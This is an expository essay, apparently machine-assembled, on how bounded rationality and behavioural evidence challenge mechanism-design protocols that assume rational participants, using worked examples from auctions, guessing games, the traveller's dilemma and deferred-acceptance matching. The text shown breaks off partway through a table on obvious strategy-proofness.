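# Bounded Rationality and Behavioural Economics as Challenges to Protocols That Assume Rational Participants

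## What it means for a protocol to assume rational participants

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, school admissions, votes and other collective decisions so that self-interested participants reach a good result. Its theorems usually assume that participants are rational, meaning they reason without error, maximise expected utility and care only about their own payoff. Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose, and since the 1970s it has produced evidence against each part of that assumption. How useful the theorems remain for ordinary people depends on the protocol and on how people depart from the assumption.

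### A second-price auction

A seller invites sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Sellers of collectors' postage stamps had used it as early as 1893, according to Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

A bidder who values the item at 10 receives a payoff of 10 minus the price for winning and 0 for losing. This payoff depends on the highest rival bid as follows.

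| Highest rival bid | Bidding 7 | Bidding 10 | Bidding 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12. If that bid is 11, the bidder wins, pays 11 for something worth 10, and loses 1. Bidding 7 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 10 does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. The same argument works for any value and any other bid, because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay if they do.

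If everyone bids their value, the item goes to the person who values it most and the seller receives the second-highest value. Bidders also avoid the work of guessing what others will do, which Vickrey counted as a real economic gain. The outcome for the seller depends on each bidder knowing what the item is worth to them, whatever others think of it, on nobody colluding, and on the second-highest bid being genuine. Vickrey discussed collusion and fake bids at some length, but he passed quickly over the condition that bidders will see the argument in the table and act on it.

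Suppose a rival who values the item at 9 bids 12 in a second-price auction against a truthful bidder who values it at 10. The rival wins, pays 10 and loses 1, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The seller collects 10, where truthful bidding would have brought 9.

### The vocabulary

A *protocol* (economists say "mechanism") is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do and what outcome and payment follow. Second-price auctions and majority votes are examples. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, described participants as sending messages and a fixed rule as assigning an outcome to each collection of messages.

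*Expected utility* is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It matters when the winner pays their own bid, as in a first-price auction. If the item is worth 10 to a bidder, and money is counted as utility, a bid of 8 with an even chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A bid of 6 with a one-in-five chance has 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so 8 is the better bid.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium of the first-price auction for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With two bidders, each bids half their value. If the rival follows this rule, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability 2b. The expected gain is therefore 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value.

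A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. Bidding one's value is dominant in a second-price auction, but bidding half one's value is not dominant in a first-price auction. For example, if a rival never bids above 0.25, a bidder with value 0.8 does better bidding slightly over 0.25 than bidding 0.4.

A protocol is *incentive-compatible* if following the rules, or reporting truthfully, is each rational participant's best choice. For example, a first-price auctioneer might ask two bidders for their values, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and enter half of each reported value as that person's bid. Each bidder then does best by telling the truth if the other does too. A protocol is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, as in the second-price auction. The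 auction that halves reports is not strategy-proof, because a bidder with value 0.8 facing a rival who never reports more than 0.5 would do better to report just over 0.5. Hurwicz originally defined incentive compatibility in this stronger sense, and later writers extended the term to cases where truth-telling is best on average, given that others tell the truth.

Strategy-proofness asks much less of people. They need no theory of their rivals, only an understanding of their own position.

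### The revelation principle

The auctioneer who halves reports illustrates the revelation principle. Under this principle, an incentive-compatible protocol in which participants report their private information can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any protocol.

The proof starts with a protocol and an equilibrium in which a participant with private information t sends the message m(t). A second protocol has participants report t directly and applies the outcome that the original rules attached to m(t). A participant who falsely reports t′ gets the outcome that m(t′) would have brought under the original rules. Lying therefore cannot benefit the participant, because m(t) was already the best message in the original equilibrium.

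Designers rely on the revelation principle because the set of all possible protocols is too large to search, while the set of truthful reporting protocols is well defined. If no truthful protocol reaches a goal, no protocol does. The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* (2007) gives an example in which Erika owns a piano and Peter may want to buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both named their true values, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more. But Erika does better by naming a price slightly above her true value. She risks only the sales on which she would have earned almost nothing, and she gets a higher price on the rest. Peter names a price below his true value for the same reason. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's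 by at least a quarter, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol with voluntary participation can do better. The revelation principle lets such a proof cover even protocols nobody has thought of yet.

The principle shows that a protocol has a good equilibrium, but the same protocol may have bad ones too. It also doesn't establish whether participants can see that honesty is in their interest. Li traces this gap to the theory's origins, when economists treated a mechanism as a metaphor for everyday dealings such as shopping and haggling, which people can do well without recognising the abstract version. But when a mechanism is an actual form that a parent or bidder fills in, it matters a great deal whether they understand it. The proof also assumes that participants judge an outcome the same way under both protocols,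 but loss-averse people may not.

### Three assumptions in one phrase

"Rational participant" bundles together error-free reasoning, expected-utility preferences and self-interest. A person can violate any one of these and satisfy the other two.

Error-free reasoning means that participants understand the rules and find their best action. Myerson (1992) calls players "intelligent" when they know at least as much about the game as the social scientist studying it. For the second-price bidder, this means working through the table above. A bidder who bids 12 because a higher bid wins more often has missed that every extra win loses money.

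Expected-utility preferences are a separate matter. Picture a first-price bidder with value 0.6 who makes no slips of logic but gives each chance of winning the weight of its square, so that an even chance counts as a quarter. Against a rival who bids half their value, this bidder's best bid is two-thirds of value, or 0.4, where the standard bidder would offer 0.3. A standard rival with value 0.7 bids 0.35 and loses the item to someone who values it less. The second-price auction is more forgiving here. Bidding 10 is at least as good in every row of the table, so it remains the best choice however oddly a person weighs the rows. (The exception is a person whose feelings about one row depend on what might have happened in another.)

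The assumption of self-interest fails when participants want to help or harm others. A bidder who understands the auction perfectly and values the item at 5 may still bid 9 purely to make a wealthy rival they resent pay 9.

Thaler's *Behavioral Economics* (2016) divides the standard model a little differently. It includes unbiased beliefs and unlimited willpower, and allows the standard agent some kindness to friends and family so long as self-interest remains the main motive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017) similarly lists limited willpower alongside limited cognition and a concern for fairness. The assumption also appears outside economics. According to *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (2015), a survey of schemes that reward people for collecting data, every game-theoretic design up to then implicitly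 assumed that users were perfectly rational.

Relaxing different rationality assumptions can have opposite consequences for the same protocol. If Erika and Peter were scrupulously honest, the piano would change hands whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller. If they instead held wrong expectations about each other, the designer might be no better off. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) drops the requirement that participants hold correct expectations. It finds that, for a broad class of theories of how they then behave, a designer who wants the intended result to be the only possible one still needs incentive compatibility. Efficient bilateral trade therefore remains impossible under these conditions.

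### The challenge as an argument

Put in full, the behavioural challenge to a protocol has four premises.

1. The protocol's guarantee depends on participants choosing the action that the designer predicts.
2. People depart from that action systematically.
3. High stakes, experience, competition and software do not remove the departures.
4. The departures damage the outcome that the designer wanted.

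If all four claims hold, a proof of incentive compatibility gives little reason to expect the promised outcome in practice. A defender of the protocol needs to refute only one, and which one can be refuted may differ between protocols.

A protocol's guarantee may hold even when participants do not behave exactly as assumed. In a second-price auction, if the person who values the item most bids 12 when it is worth 10 to them, and everyone else bids truthfully, the winner and the price do not change. A more general defence would show that outcomes stay close to what the protocol promises whenever participants' choices are close to the best ones. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) studies the seller's problem when buyers, through inexperience or bias, choose only near-optimally. Finding the seller's best protocol is then a fundamentally different optimisation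 problem from the classical one, so a designer cannot assume that a small correction to the textbook answer will be enough. Some computer scientists go further and build protocols that tolerate a limited number of Byzantine participants, who may behave in any way at all.

The word "systematically" also matters. Economists long argued that random errors cancel out on average, and Thaler replies that psychologists have found errors with a predictable direction. He is right, but in an auction the economists' argument is weak even if errors are random, because the price depends on the highest bids rather than the average. Suppose ten bidders all value an item at 10, and each bids up to 2 too high or too low at random, with no bias. The average bid is 10, but the price is the second-highest bid, which on average is about 11.3, so the winner typically overpays. Laboratory evidence also shows large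 errors that persist. In an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues that Li describes, second-price auctions ended at the theoretically correct price no more than 20% of the time.

To rebut the claim that errors persist, a defender of the protocol would need evidence from its particular setting that they fade, such as bidders who learn to bid their true values with practice, or software that bids correctly for them. Thaler points out that the two usual remedies, practice and high stakes, rarely occur together, since people buy milk twice a week but a house only a few times in their lives.

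The claim critics most often take for granted is that departures from rationality do damage. The overbidder with value 9 made the auction inefficient but raised the seller's revenue, so whether that counts as damage depends on what the auction is for. Honest piano traders would improve on the rational outcome. Designers may even welcome confusion. Li cites a formal argument by two other economists, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, that a designer might profit from using a complicated protocol to confuse unsophisticated participants.

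Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, accepts that experiments regularly find foolish behaviour, but defends the assumption of rationality because he thinks the purpose of the theory is to find flaws in institutions. If things go badly in a model with flawed people, nobody can tell whether to reform the institution or educate the people, but if they go badly with flawless people, the institution is at fault. This is probably the best argument for the assumption, and it is a good reason to use it as a diagnostic test. It does not show that an institution that passes the test will work, which is what the seller in the auction wants to know. An institution can also fail the test and still do well with real people, as the piano trade would between honest neighbours. Thaler makes the related complaint that economists have asked a single theory both to characterise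 optimal behaviour and to predict actual behaviour, when it is only suited to the first job.

### Mistakes, unusual preferences and omitted payoffs

A bid of 12 on an item worth 10, which an observer might call irrational, could have at least three explanations. The bidder may have misunderstood the rule, which is a mistake. The bidder may understand the rule but dislike losing to this particular rival enough to accept the risk, which is an unusual preference. Or the bidder may be a shill whom the seller has paid to push up the price, in which case the bid is rational and the designer has left the payment out of the model.

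Vickrey worried that sellers might use shills and that the top bidder might bribe the second-highest bidder to withdraw, which would lower the price to the third-highest bid. He suggested institutional remedies, such as having a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and deliver them together, and publishing the terms of sale.

Telling a mistake from a preference is harder, because both can produce the same bid. Gilboa, in *Questions in Decision Theory*, proposes that behaviour is rational for a person if they do not want to change it after seeing it analysed. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this experimentally. Subjects first reported, with money at stake, which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose among lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices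 to fit the axiom, which suggests that a good share of the violations were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. However, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on the question, and notes that if people knowingly keep to their violations, expected utility may be the wrong standard for judging them. These experiments also involve choices among lotteries, and a bidder's confusion about an auction rule may respond differently to explanation.

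The right fix depends on why participants depart from the model. If they make mistakes, the designer can simplify the rules, explain them better or provide software that does the reasoning. These changes won't affect people who understand the rules and want something unusual, so for them the designer has to change the payments or the goal. If the model omits a payoff, the designer must either add it or prevent participants from obtaining it, as Vickrey proposed to do with shill bidding. The wrong fix can be worse than none, because a designer who mistakes confusion for a preference may build a protocol around an error that clearer instructions would have corrected.

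Sometimes the designer makes the mistake. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs, used to tell applicants that ranking hospitals truthfully was in their interest. Li recounts that this was false under the algorithm of the time, in which hospitals made the proposals. An applicant who distrusted the advice and ranked strategically may have been reasoning better than the programme's staff. The programme eventually fixed this by adopting an algorithm in which applicants propose, which makes the advice correct for all practical purposes.

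## Bounded rationality: limits on how people reason

*Bounded rationality* is decision-making limited by information, time and computing ability. A participant may want what the designer assumes and still be unable to work out how to get it. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics.

### Good enough instead of best

According to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), the standard theory requires people to know what each option could lead to, put a value on every outcome, rank the outcomes consistently and, under the expected-utility rule, know the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform, or can perform, these computations in decisions of any complexity. In chess, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon cut the number of sequences worth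 examining to fewer than a hundred by looking only for positions that were clearly won.

Simon proposed that people instead look for an option that is good enough, meaning one that meets their *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches that level. If good offers come easily, the seller raises the level. If they don't, the seller lowers it and eventually finds a buyer. Simon named this strategy *satisficing* slightly later.

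Many economists would reply that such a seller is optimising, once one counts the cost of searching and thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this reading soon became popular in economics and remains common. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $200. If the seller's acceptance price is r, the next offer improves on r by (20,000 − r)²/20,000 on average. That equals $200 when r is $18,000, so the seller should take the first offer above $18,000. A satisficing seller with the same threshold would behave identically, but would not have reached it by optimising.

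Simon worked through a more general version of the calculation and pointed out that it requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. His central argument was that people generally lack this knowledge and don't know what further search would cost. If buyers never pay more than $16,000, a seller who trusts a calculated minimum of $18,000 turns everyone away. A satisficer who starts at the same price lowers it after a few bad weeks and sells. The calculating seller could also revise the estimates, but working out the best way to revise them is harder than the original problem.

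The difference between satisficers and maximizers matters to a designer because they respond differently to incentives. Suppose a reporting scheme pays 6 for careful work and 5 for a quick guess, and a participant is content with 4. That person will keep doing whichever they try first. Raising the reward for careful work to 8 will not change their behaviour, but making careful work the default might. The same inertia can protect a flawed protocol, since people who are content with the payoff from honesty do not look for a profitable way to cheat.

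### When simple rules beat calculation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality* that economists misread Simon's idea as optimisation under constraints, while psychologists misread it as the study of biases. He goes further than Simon in *Homo Heuristicus*, where he and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information can make people's judgements more accurate as well as quicker.

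Suppose someone predicts house prices from ten features using twenty past sales. A regression estimates a separate weight for each feature, and with so little data the weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. A rule that weights every feature equally is systematically wrong, but its weights don't vary with the sample, so its total error may be smaller. Equal-weight rules commonly predict better than regression on small data sets. *Ecological rationality* is this fit between a rule and the environment in which a person uses it.

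According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known and the problem is small enough to solve. It can do better when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when no computer can find the best answer. Even then, somebody has to pick the right simple rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that no single rule performs well on all the common benchmark data sets, although for almost every data set some simple rule does.

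Protocol designers have an advantage here because they design the environment participants face. For example, bidding what an item is worth to you is the right rule in a second-price auction, but it guarantees zero profit in a first-price auction.

### Guessing what others will guess

Many protocols require participants to predict each other's choices, which also depend on predictions. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) measured how far people carry this reasoning. In each group of 15 to 18 people, everyone wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13.

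The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If everyone chose 30, the target of two-thirds of the average would be 20, so each player would want to go lower, and the same holds for any number above 0. But a player might instead assume that the others choose at random, which gives an average of 50 and makes the best reply about 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 chooses about 22, and one who expects 22 chooses about 15. *Level-k reasoning* is the theory that people stop after some small number k of these steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on.

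The 67 players in Nagel's experiment guessed 36.7 on average in the first round, and nobody chose the equilibrium of 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, which correspond to one and two steps of reasoning, and no more than a tenth corresponded to three or more. The best choice, given the other guesses, was about 25, so a player who chose 0 because they expected everyone else to do the same would have lost. Guesses fell over four rounds, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. They mostly started from the previous round's average and again reasoned about two steps.

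A designer can therefore ask how many steps of reasoning a protocol's guarantee needs. Take a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where the equilibrium is to bid half one's value. If a level-1 bidder expects the rival to bid at random between 0 and 1, a bid of b wins with probability b, instead of 2b as in equilibrium. The best bid is still half one's value, so every higher level bids the same way, and shallow reasoning does no harm in this auction.

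Voluntary disclosure demands much more reasoning. Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5 in equal numbers, can prove the quality for free, and otherwise receive a price equal to the average quality of the silent sellers' goods. If all were silent, that average would be 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 disclose. The average among the rest drops to 2, so sellers of quality 3 disclose. It then drops to 1.5, so sellers of quality 2 disclose. In theory, buyers can then infer every seller's quality without a legal requirement to disclose, but the seller of quality 2 has to follow the argument through three rounds and trust that others have done so. Experiments have often found incomplete disclosure, and *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) examines limited depth of reasoning as the explanation.

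People may also form beliefs about others from little evidence. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes an election with a left, a centre and a right candidate, in which each voter asks two acquaintances how they plan to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter considers the race settled and votes for their own favourite. If they name different candidates, the voter chooses whichever of the two they prefer. Suppose 40% of voters favour the left, 40% the right and 20% the centre, and the centre is everyone else's second choice. Voting intentions stabilise when about 24% of left and right voters have switched to the centre. The centre candidate then wins with 39% of the vote to about 30% for each rival, despite being the first choice of the fewest voters. Rubinstein offers this as a story rather than a forecast, but it shows how a rough way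 of forming beliefs can decide a vote even when the voting rules stay the same.

### How much compliance an incentive buys

Someone who understands a protocol imperfectly may notice a large difference in payoff but miss a small one. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on this idea. In its most common form, the probability that a player takes action a is exp(μ × u(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available actions, where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and μ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At μ = 0 people choose at random, and as μ grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

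Each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others make mistakes too. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, the probabilities with which each player chooses their actions are an error-prone response to the other players' probabilities. As the errors shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

A participant who can either follow the rules or break them will follow them with probability 1/(1 + exp(−μd)), where d is how much higher the payoff from following is. The results for μ = 1 are as follows.

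| Advantage of following the rules | Chance that one participant follows them | Chance that ten participants all do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

All four protocols are equally incentive-compatible, since the definition sets no minimum margin. Textbook designs often keep this margin as small as possible to save money on rewards, so honesty is only just worth it. At that point the formula gives a compliance rate of one half.

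Strategy-proofness doesn't protect against this. A second-price bidder who offers 12 for an item worth 10 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between 10 and 12. If that bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, this happens one time in ten and the average loss is then 1, so the expected loss from overbidding is 0.1. Under the formula, a bidder choosing between 10 and 12 bids truthfully 52% of the time. This figure leaves out the difficulty people have with contingent reasoning, which means thinking through each possible case separately.

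The number of possible false reports also matters. If there are nine and each pays 1 less than the truth, the chance of a true report is only 23%. This result is partly an artefact, because listing the same false report twice under two names would also lower the predicted chance of a true report, which makes little sense as psychology.

### The traveller's dilemma

The best-known demonstration that margins matter comes from a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two identical antiques and asks each owner separately to claim between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the airline also transfers an amount R from the owner who claimed more to the one who claimed less. If the claims are 210 and 250 and R is 5, the owners receive 215 and 205.

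In the traveller's dilemma, each traveller earns the most by claiming 1 less than the other, unless the other claims 180. No rational traveller therefore claims 300, which rules out 299 as well, and the same reasoning eliminates every claim above 180. This holds for any R above 1.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students play the game once with a penalty of R = 180 and once with R = 5, with other games in between. With the large penalty, close to 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. An airline that relied on the equilibrium would have expected either penalty to stop all inflated claims.

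The payoffs help explain why the students did this. Someone who claims 300 against a rival's 180 receives 175 under the small penalty, only 5 less than by claiming 180, but nothing under the large penalty. A level-1 traveller, who thinks all rival claims equally likely, does best by claiming about 290 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180. The students who claimed high against other high claimants also earned far more than they would have in equilibrium, so "mistake" is a poor description of their choice.

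Repetition did not remove the effect. Goeree and Holt cite an earlier experiment in which people played several rounds with changing partners and claims could run from 80 to 200. Average claims in the last three rounds were 195 at a penalty of 5, 186 at 10, 119 at 20, 138 at 25, 85 at 50 and 81 at 80. Claims fell towards the equilibrium as the penalty rose, except between penalties of 20 and 25.

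A similar problem affects protocols that rely on unpredictability, such as random inspections. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the options, so a change in a player's own payoffs should not change how often that player chooses each option. Goeree and Holt raised one player's prize for matching on one of the options from 80 cents to $3.20. That player should still have chosen each option half the time, but 96% of those in the role chose the option with the larger prize.

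### Using limits on reasoning to catch liars

So far, limited reasoning has mostly made the designer's job harder. Rubinstein and Jacob Glazer asked whether it could be useful. In their example, the director of a business programme wants to admit only candidates with consistent preferences among three options, a, b and c. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has circular preferences and should be rejected. The application form has one question for each pair of options, and the director must by law publish the conditions for admission. If the only condition is that the answers must not be circular, everyone gets in, because a candidate with circular preferences changes one answer.

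The model specifies how candidates cheat. They check their honest answers against the conditions, each of the form "if you prefer this, then you must prefer that". When their answers break a condition, they reverse the answer in the "then" part and check again. If that fails, they go back to their honest answers and try the same repair on any other condition they have broken. If no repair works, they submit their honest answers.

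The director then adds two conditions. Anyone who prefers a to both other options must prefer c to b, and anyone who prefers c to both others must prefer a to b. A consistent candidate who ranks the options a, b, c breaks the first condition but gets in by lying about which of b and c they prefer. The circular candidate breaks only the original rule. Reversing the answer about a and c produces the ranking a, b, c, which the new conditions reject, so this candidate gives up. Every consistent candidate gets in and no circular one does.

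Candidates with two of the six consistent rankings get in only by lying, and Rubinstein reports that no set of conditions would separate the groups without some such lies. This is an exception to the revelation principle. If the director accepted the ranking a, b, c, the circular candidates would find it too. The principle's proof relies on participants being able to imitate anyone else's message, but these candidates can find only lies close to the truth about themselves.

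The scheme is fragile, though. If the circular candidate keeps the changed answers instead of going back to the honest ones, and repairs the new violation in the same way, he reaches the ranking a, c, b, which passes. A candidate can therefore defeat the director with one extra step of reasoning, or by copying the answers of a friend who got in last year. Glazer and Rubinstein found experimentally that many people start from the truth when they invent a lie, and that they tend to fix a broken condition by reversing the "then" answer. But a protocol that has to keep liars out needs this to be true of nearly all of them. In their later model, candidates see which past answers succeeded and can detect patterns only up to some level of complexity. Whatever that level is, the director can write a questionnaire so complex that liars almost never succeed. But anyone with a better tool for finding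 patterns would again get through.

### Fitting the data afterwards

Sceptics can object that a theorist with enough freedom to choose how people err can account for any result after seeing it. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general version of quantal response equilibrium can account for any pattern of behaviour in any game in which players choose simultaneously, even under strong restrictions on the errors. Its good fit to laboratory data is therefore not evidence in its favour.

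The exponential formula is much less flexible than the general version, because for any positive μ the action with the higher expected payoff must be chosen more often. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) answered an earlier draft of the critique by building requirements of this kind into the theory, so that data can refute it. The worry about μ remains, and Goeree and Holt accept that the best-fitting error rates will probably differ between games of very different complexity. They did fit a series of 37 simple matrix games with a single pair of parameters, which suggests that the estimates carry over between similar games. But a μ estimated from matrix games should not be applied to a school-admissions form.

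Level-k reasoning has a better record on this point, at least in the guessing game. Nagel also ran the game with targets of one-half and four-thirds of the average, and the same starting point of 50 and the same one or two steps described first guesses in all three versions. But 50 is an obvious starting point on a scale from 0 to 100. In an unfamiliar protocol, it is often hard to predict what a participant who acts without strategic thought will do, and the predictions for every higher level depend on that.

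Rubinstein answers the complaint that models of limited reasoning are arbitrary by saying that every model makes very special assumptions, including models of full rationality, and that economic theory is not meant to predict the future. The first point is fair, and the traveller's dilemma supports it, because the standard assumption predicts behaviour badly there. The second point does not help a designer, who has to predict what participants will do.

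Designers can estimate μ with one pilot of the protocol in question and test the formula with a second. Suppose that in the first pilot, an advantage of 1 for honest reports produces 73% honesty. That sets μ at 1 but does not test the formula, since some value of μ would fit any rate above one half. With μ at 1, the formula predicts 95% honesty in a second pilot with an advantage of 3. If only 80% report honestly, the 15-point shortfall must have some other cause, and larger payments may not fix it.

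## Why people fail to play dominant strategies

Many people fail to play the dominant strategy in strategy-proof protocols, both in laboratories and in the admissions systems that decide where they will study or work. These protocols should be the easiest to use well, because participants don't need to think more than a step or two ahead about their rivals. Under level-k reasoning, everyone above level 0 should play the dominant strategy.

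### Overbidding in sealed-bid auctions

Outside the laboratory it is hard to tell whether a bid is truthful, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to them. In the 1987 experiment that found so few correct prices in second-price auctions, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin therefore told each subject what a fictitious prize was worth to them and paid the winner that value minus the price. Some subjects played 30 second-price sealed-bid auctions in a row. Others played 30 *ascending auctions*, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival quit.

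In theory, ascending auctions and second-price sealed-bid auctions are equivalent. Choosing when to quit is like choosing a bid, since the highest choice wins and the winner pays the second-highest. But Li reports that 76% of the ascending auctions ended at the correct price, which is the second-highest value, compared with at most 20% of the sealed-bid auctions. Subjects in the ascending auctions quickly learned to quit when the price reached their value, while prices in the sealed-bid auctions were still far from correct after 30 rounds.

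Sealed bidders tend to end up bidding too much. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch discuss an experiment in which subjects began by bidding well below their values. With practice, about 40% of sealed bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, against fewer than 20% in ascending auctions. Kagel and colleagues wrote that the drawback of overbidding is "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure".

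### How deferred acceptance works

The other main evidence comes from *deferred acceptance*, an algorithm for matching applicants to schools or jobs that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants submit ranked lists, schools rank applicants by priority, and a computer then follows these steps.

1. Each applicant applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
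3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare the new applicants with those they already hold, and may drop someone they held earlier.
4. When there are no more rejections, or the rejected applicants have run out of schools, the provisional places become final.

Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana ranks them North, South, East, and Cal ranks them South, North, East. Ben ranks North first. North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cal, and South puts Ana ahead of Cal. In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to North, which holds Ben, while South holds Cal. Ana then applies to South, which drops Cal. Cal applies to North, is rejected, and ends up at East. The result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

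Ana lost nothing by trying North first, because South had not yet permanently assigned its place. If she had put South first to be safe, she would still have got South. But if Ben's favourite had been East, she would have missed a place at North by putting South first. By the same reasoning, truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for every applicant.

Unlike deferred acceptance, many everyday queues give out places permanently as they go. If schools did this in each round, South would have kept Cal and Ana would have ended up at East, so she should have put South first. An applicant who has learned caution from such queues will bring the wrong habit to deferred acceptance.

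### Misreporting in real admissions

The American residency match adopted deferred acceptance, modified to handle couples, so that its advice to rank jobs in their true order would be sound. The modification slightly weakens strategy-proofness, but in computer experiments the probability that an applicant could gain from a false list was about 1 in 10,000. The programme also displays its advice prominently. Even so, according to Li, 17% of applicants in a survey by Alex Rees-Jones said they had submitted an untruthful list. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then recruited medical students who had recently been through the match for an experiment with the same algorithm and money at stake, and 23% of them submitted untruthful lists.

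The survey figure depends on what applicants remember and admit, and on what they count as truthful. Two other studies found mistakes without relying on self-reports. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes, and Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó studied Hungary's university admissions. Both systems let students rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Some students ranked the unfunded version higher, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain this ranking. The Israeli match had even given applicants a lecture for a general audience showing that truthful ranking was safe.

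Misreporting also varies with the rules. In a 2006 school-choice experiment, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez found that people play their dominant strategy far more often under some strategy-proof protocols than under others (cited in Zhang 2026, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*). Knowing only that a protocol is strategy-proof therefore does little to predict how many people will be truthful.

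More people misreport their preferences than are harmed by doing so. If Ana leaves North off her list because she expects Ben to take it, and he does, her mistake does not change her placement. A student who ranks a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one loses money only if they would have won the scholarship. Misreports that don't harm the applicant can still mislead a planner who uses the lists to measure demand, because North will look less popular than it is.

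Some applicants may also doubt what officials tell them. The residency match once gave applicants false assurances, and Li adds that Google wrongly implied, when it began selling advertisements by auction, that its format made truthful bidding safe. Participants who can't check the claim have some reason for caution. (Loss aversion may account for part of the misreporting too.)

### Obvious strategy-proofness

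To see why truthful sealed bidding is a dominant strategy, a bidder has to use contingent reasoning, comparing two bids separately for each possible highest rival bid. Someone who does not separate the cases sees only that either bid might win or lose and that the higher one wins more often.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difficulty into a definition. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every point where it first parts from an alternative strategy, the best possible result of the alternative is no better than the worst possible result of the strategy itself. The possible results cover everything that chance and the other participants might do, given that play has reached that point. If u is the participant's payoff, S the strategy and S′ any alternative, the condition is

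max u(S′) ≤ min u(S).

A protocol is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever their private information. To check that a strategy S is dominant in the ordinary sense, a participant must compare it with each alternative S′ case by case. Obvious dominance requires comparing only the worst result from S with the best result from S′.

For a bidder who values the item at 10, the comparisons are as follows.

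| Decision | Worst result of the truthful choice | Best result of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction, price at 8 | Stay, planning to quit at 10: 0 | Quit now: 0 |
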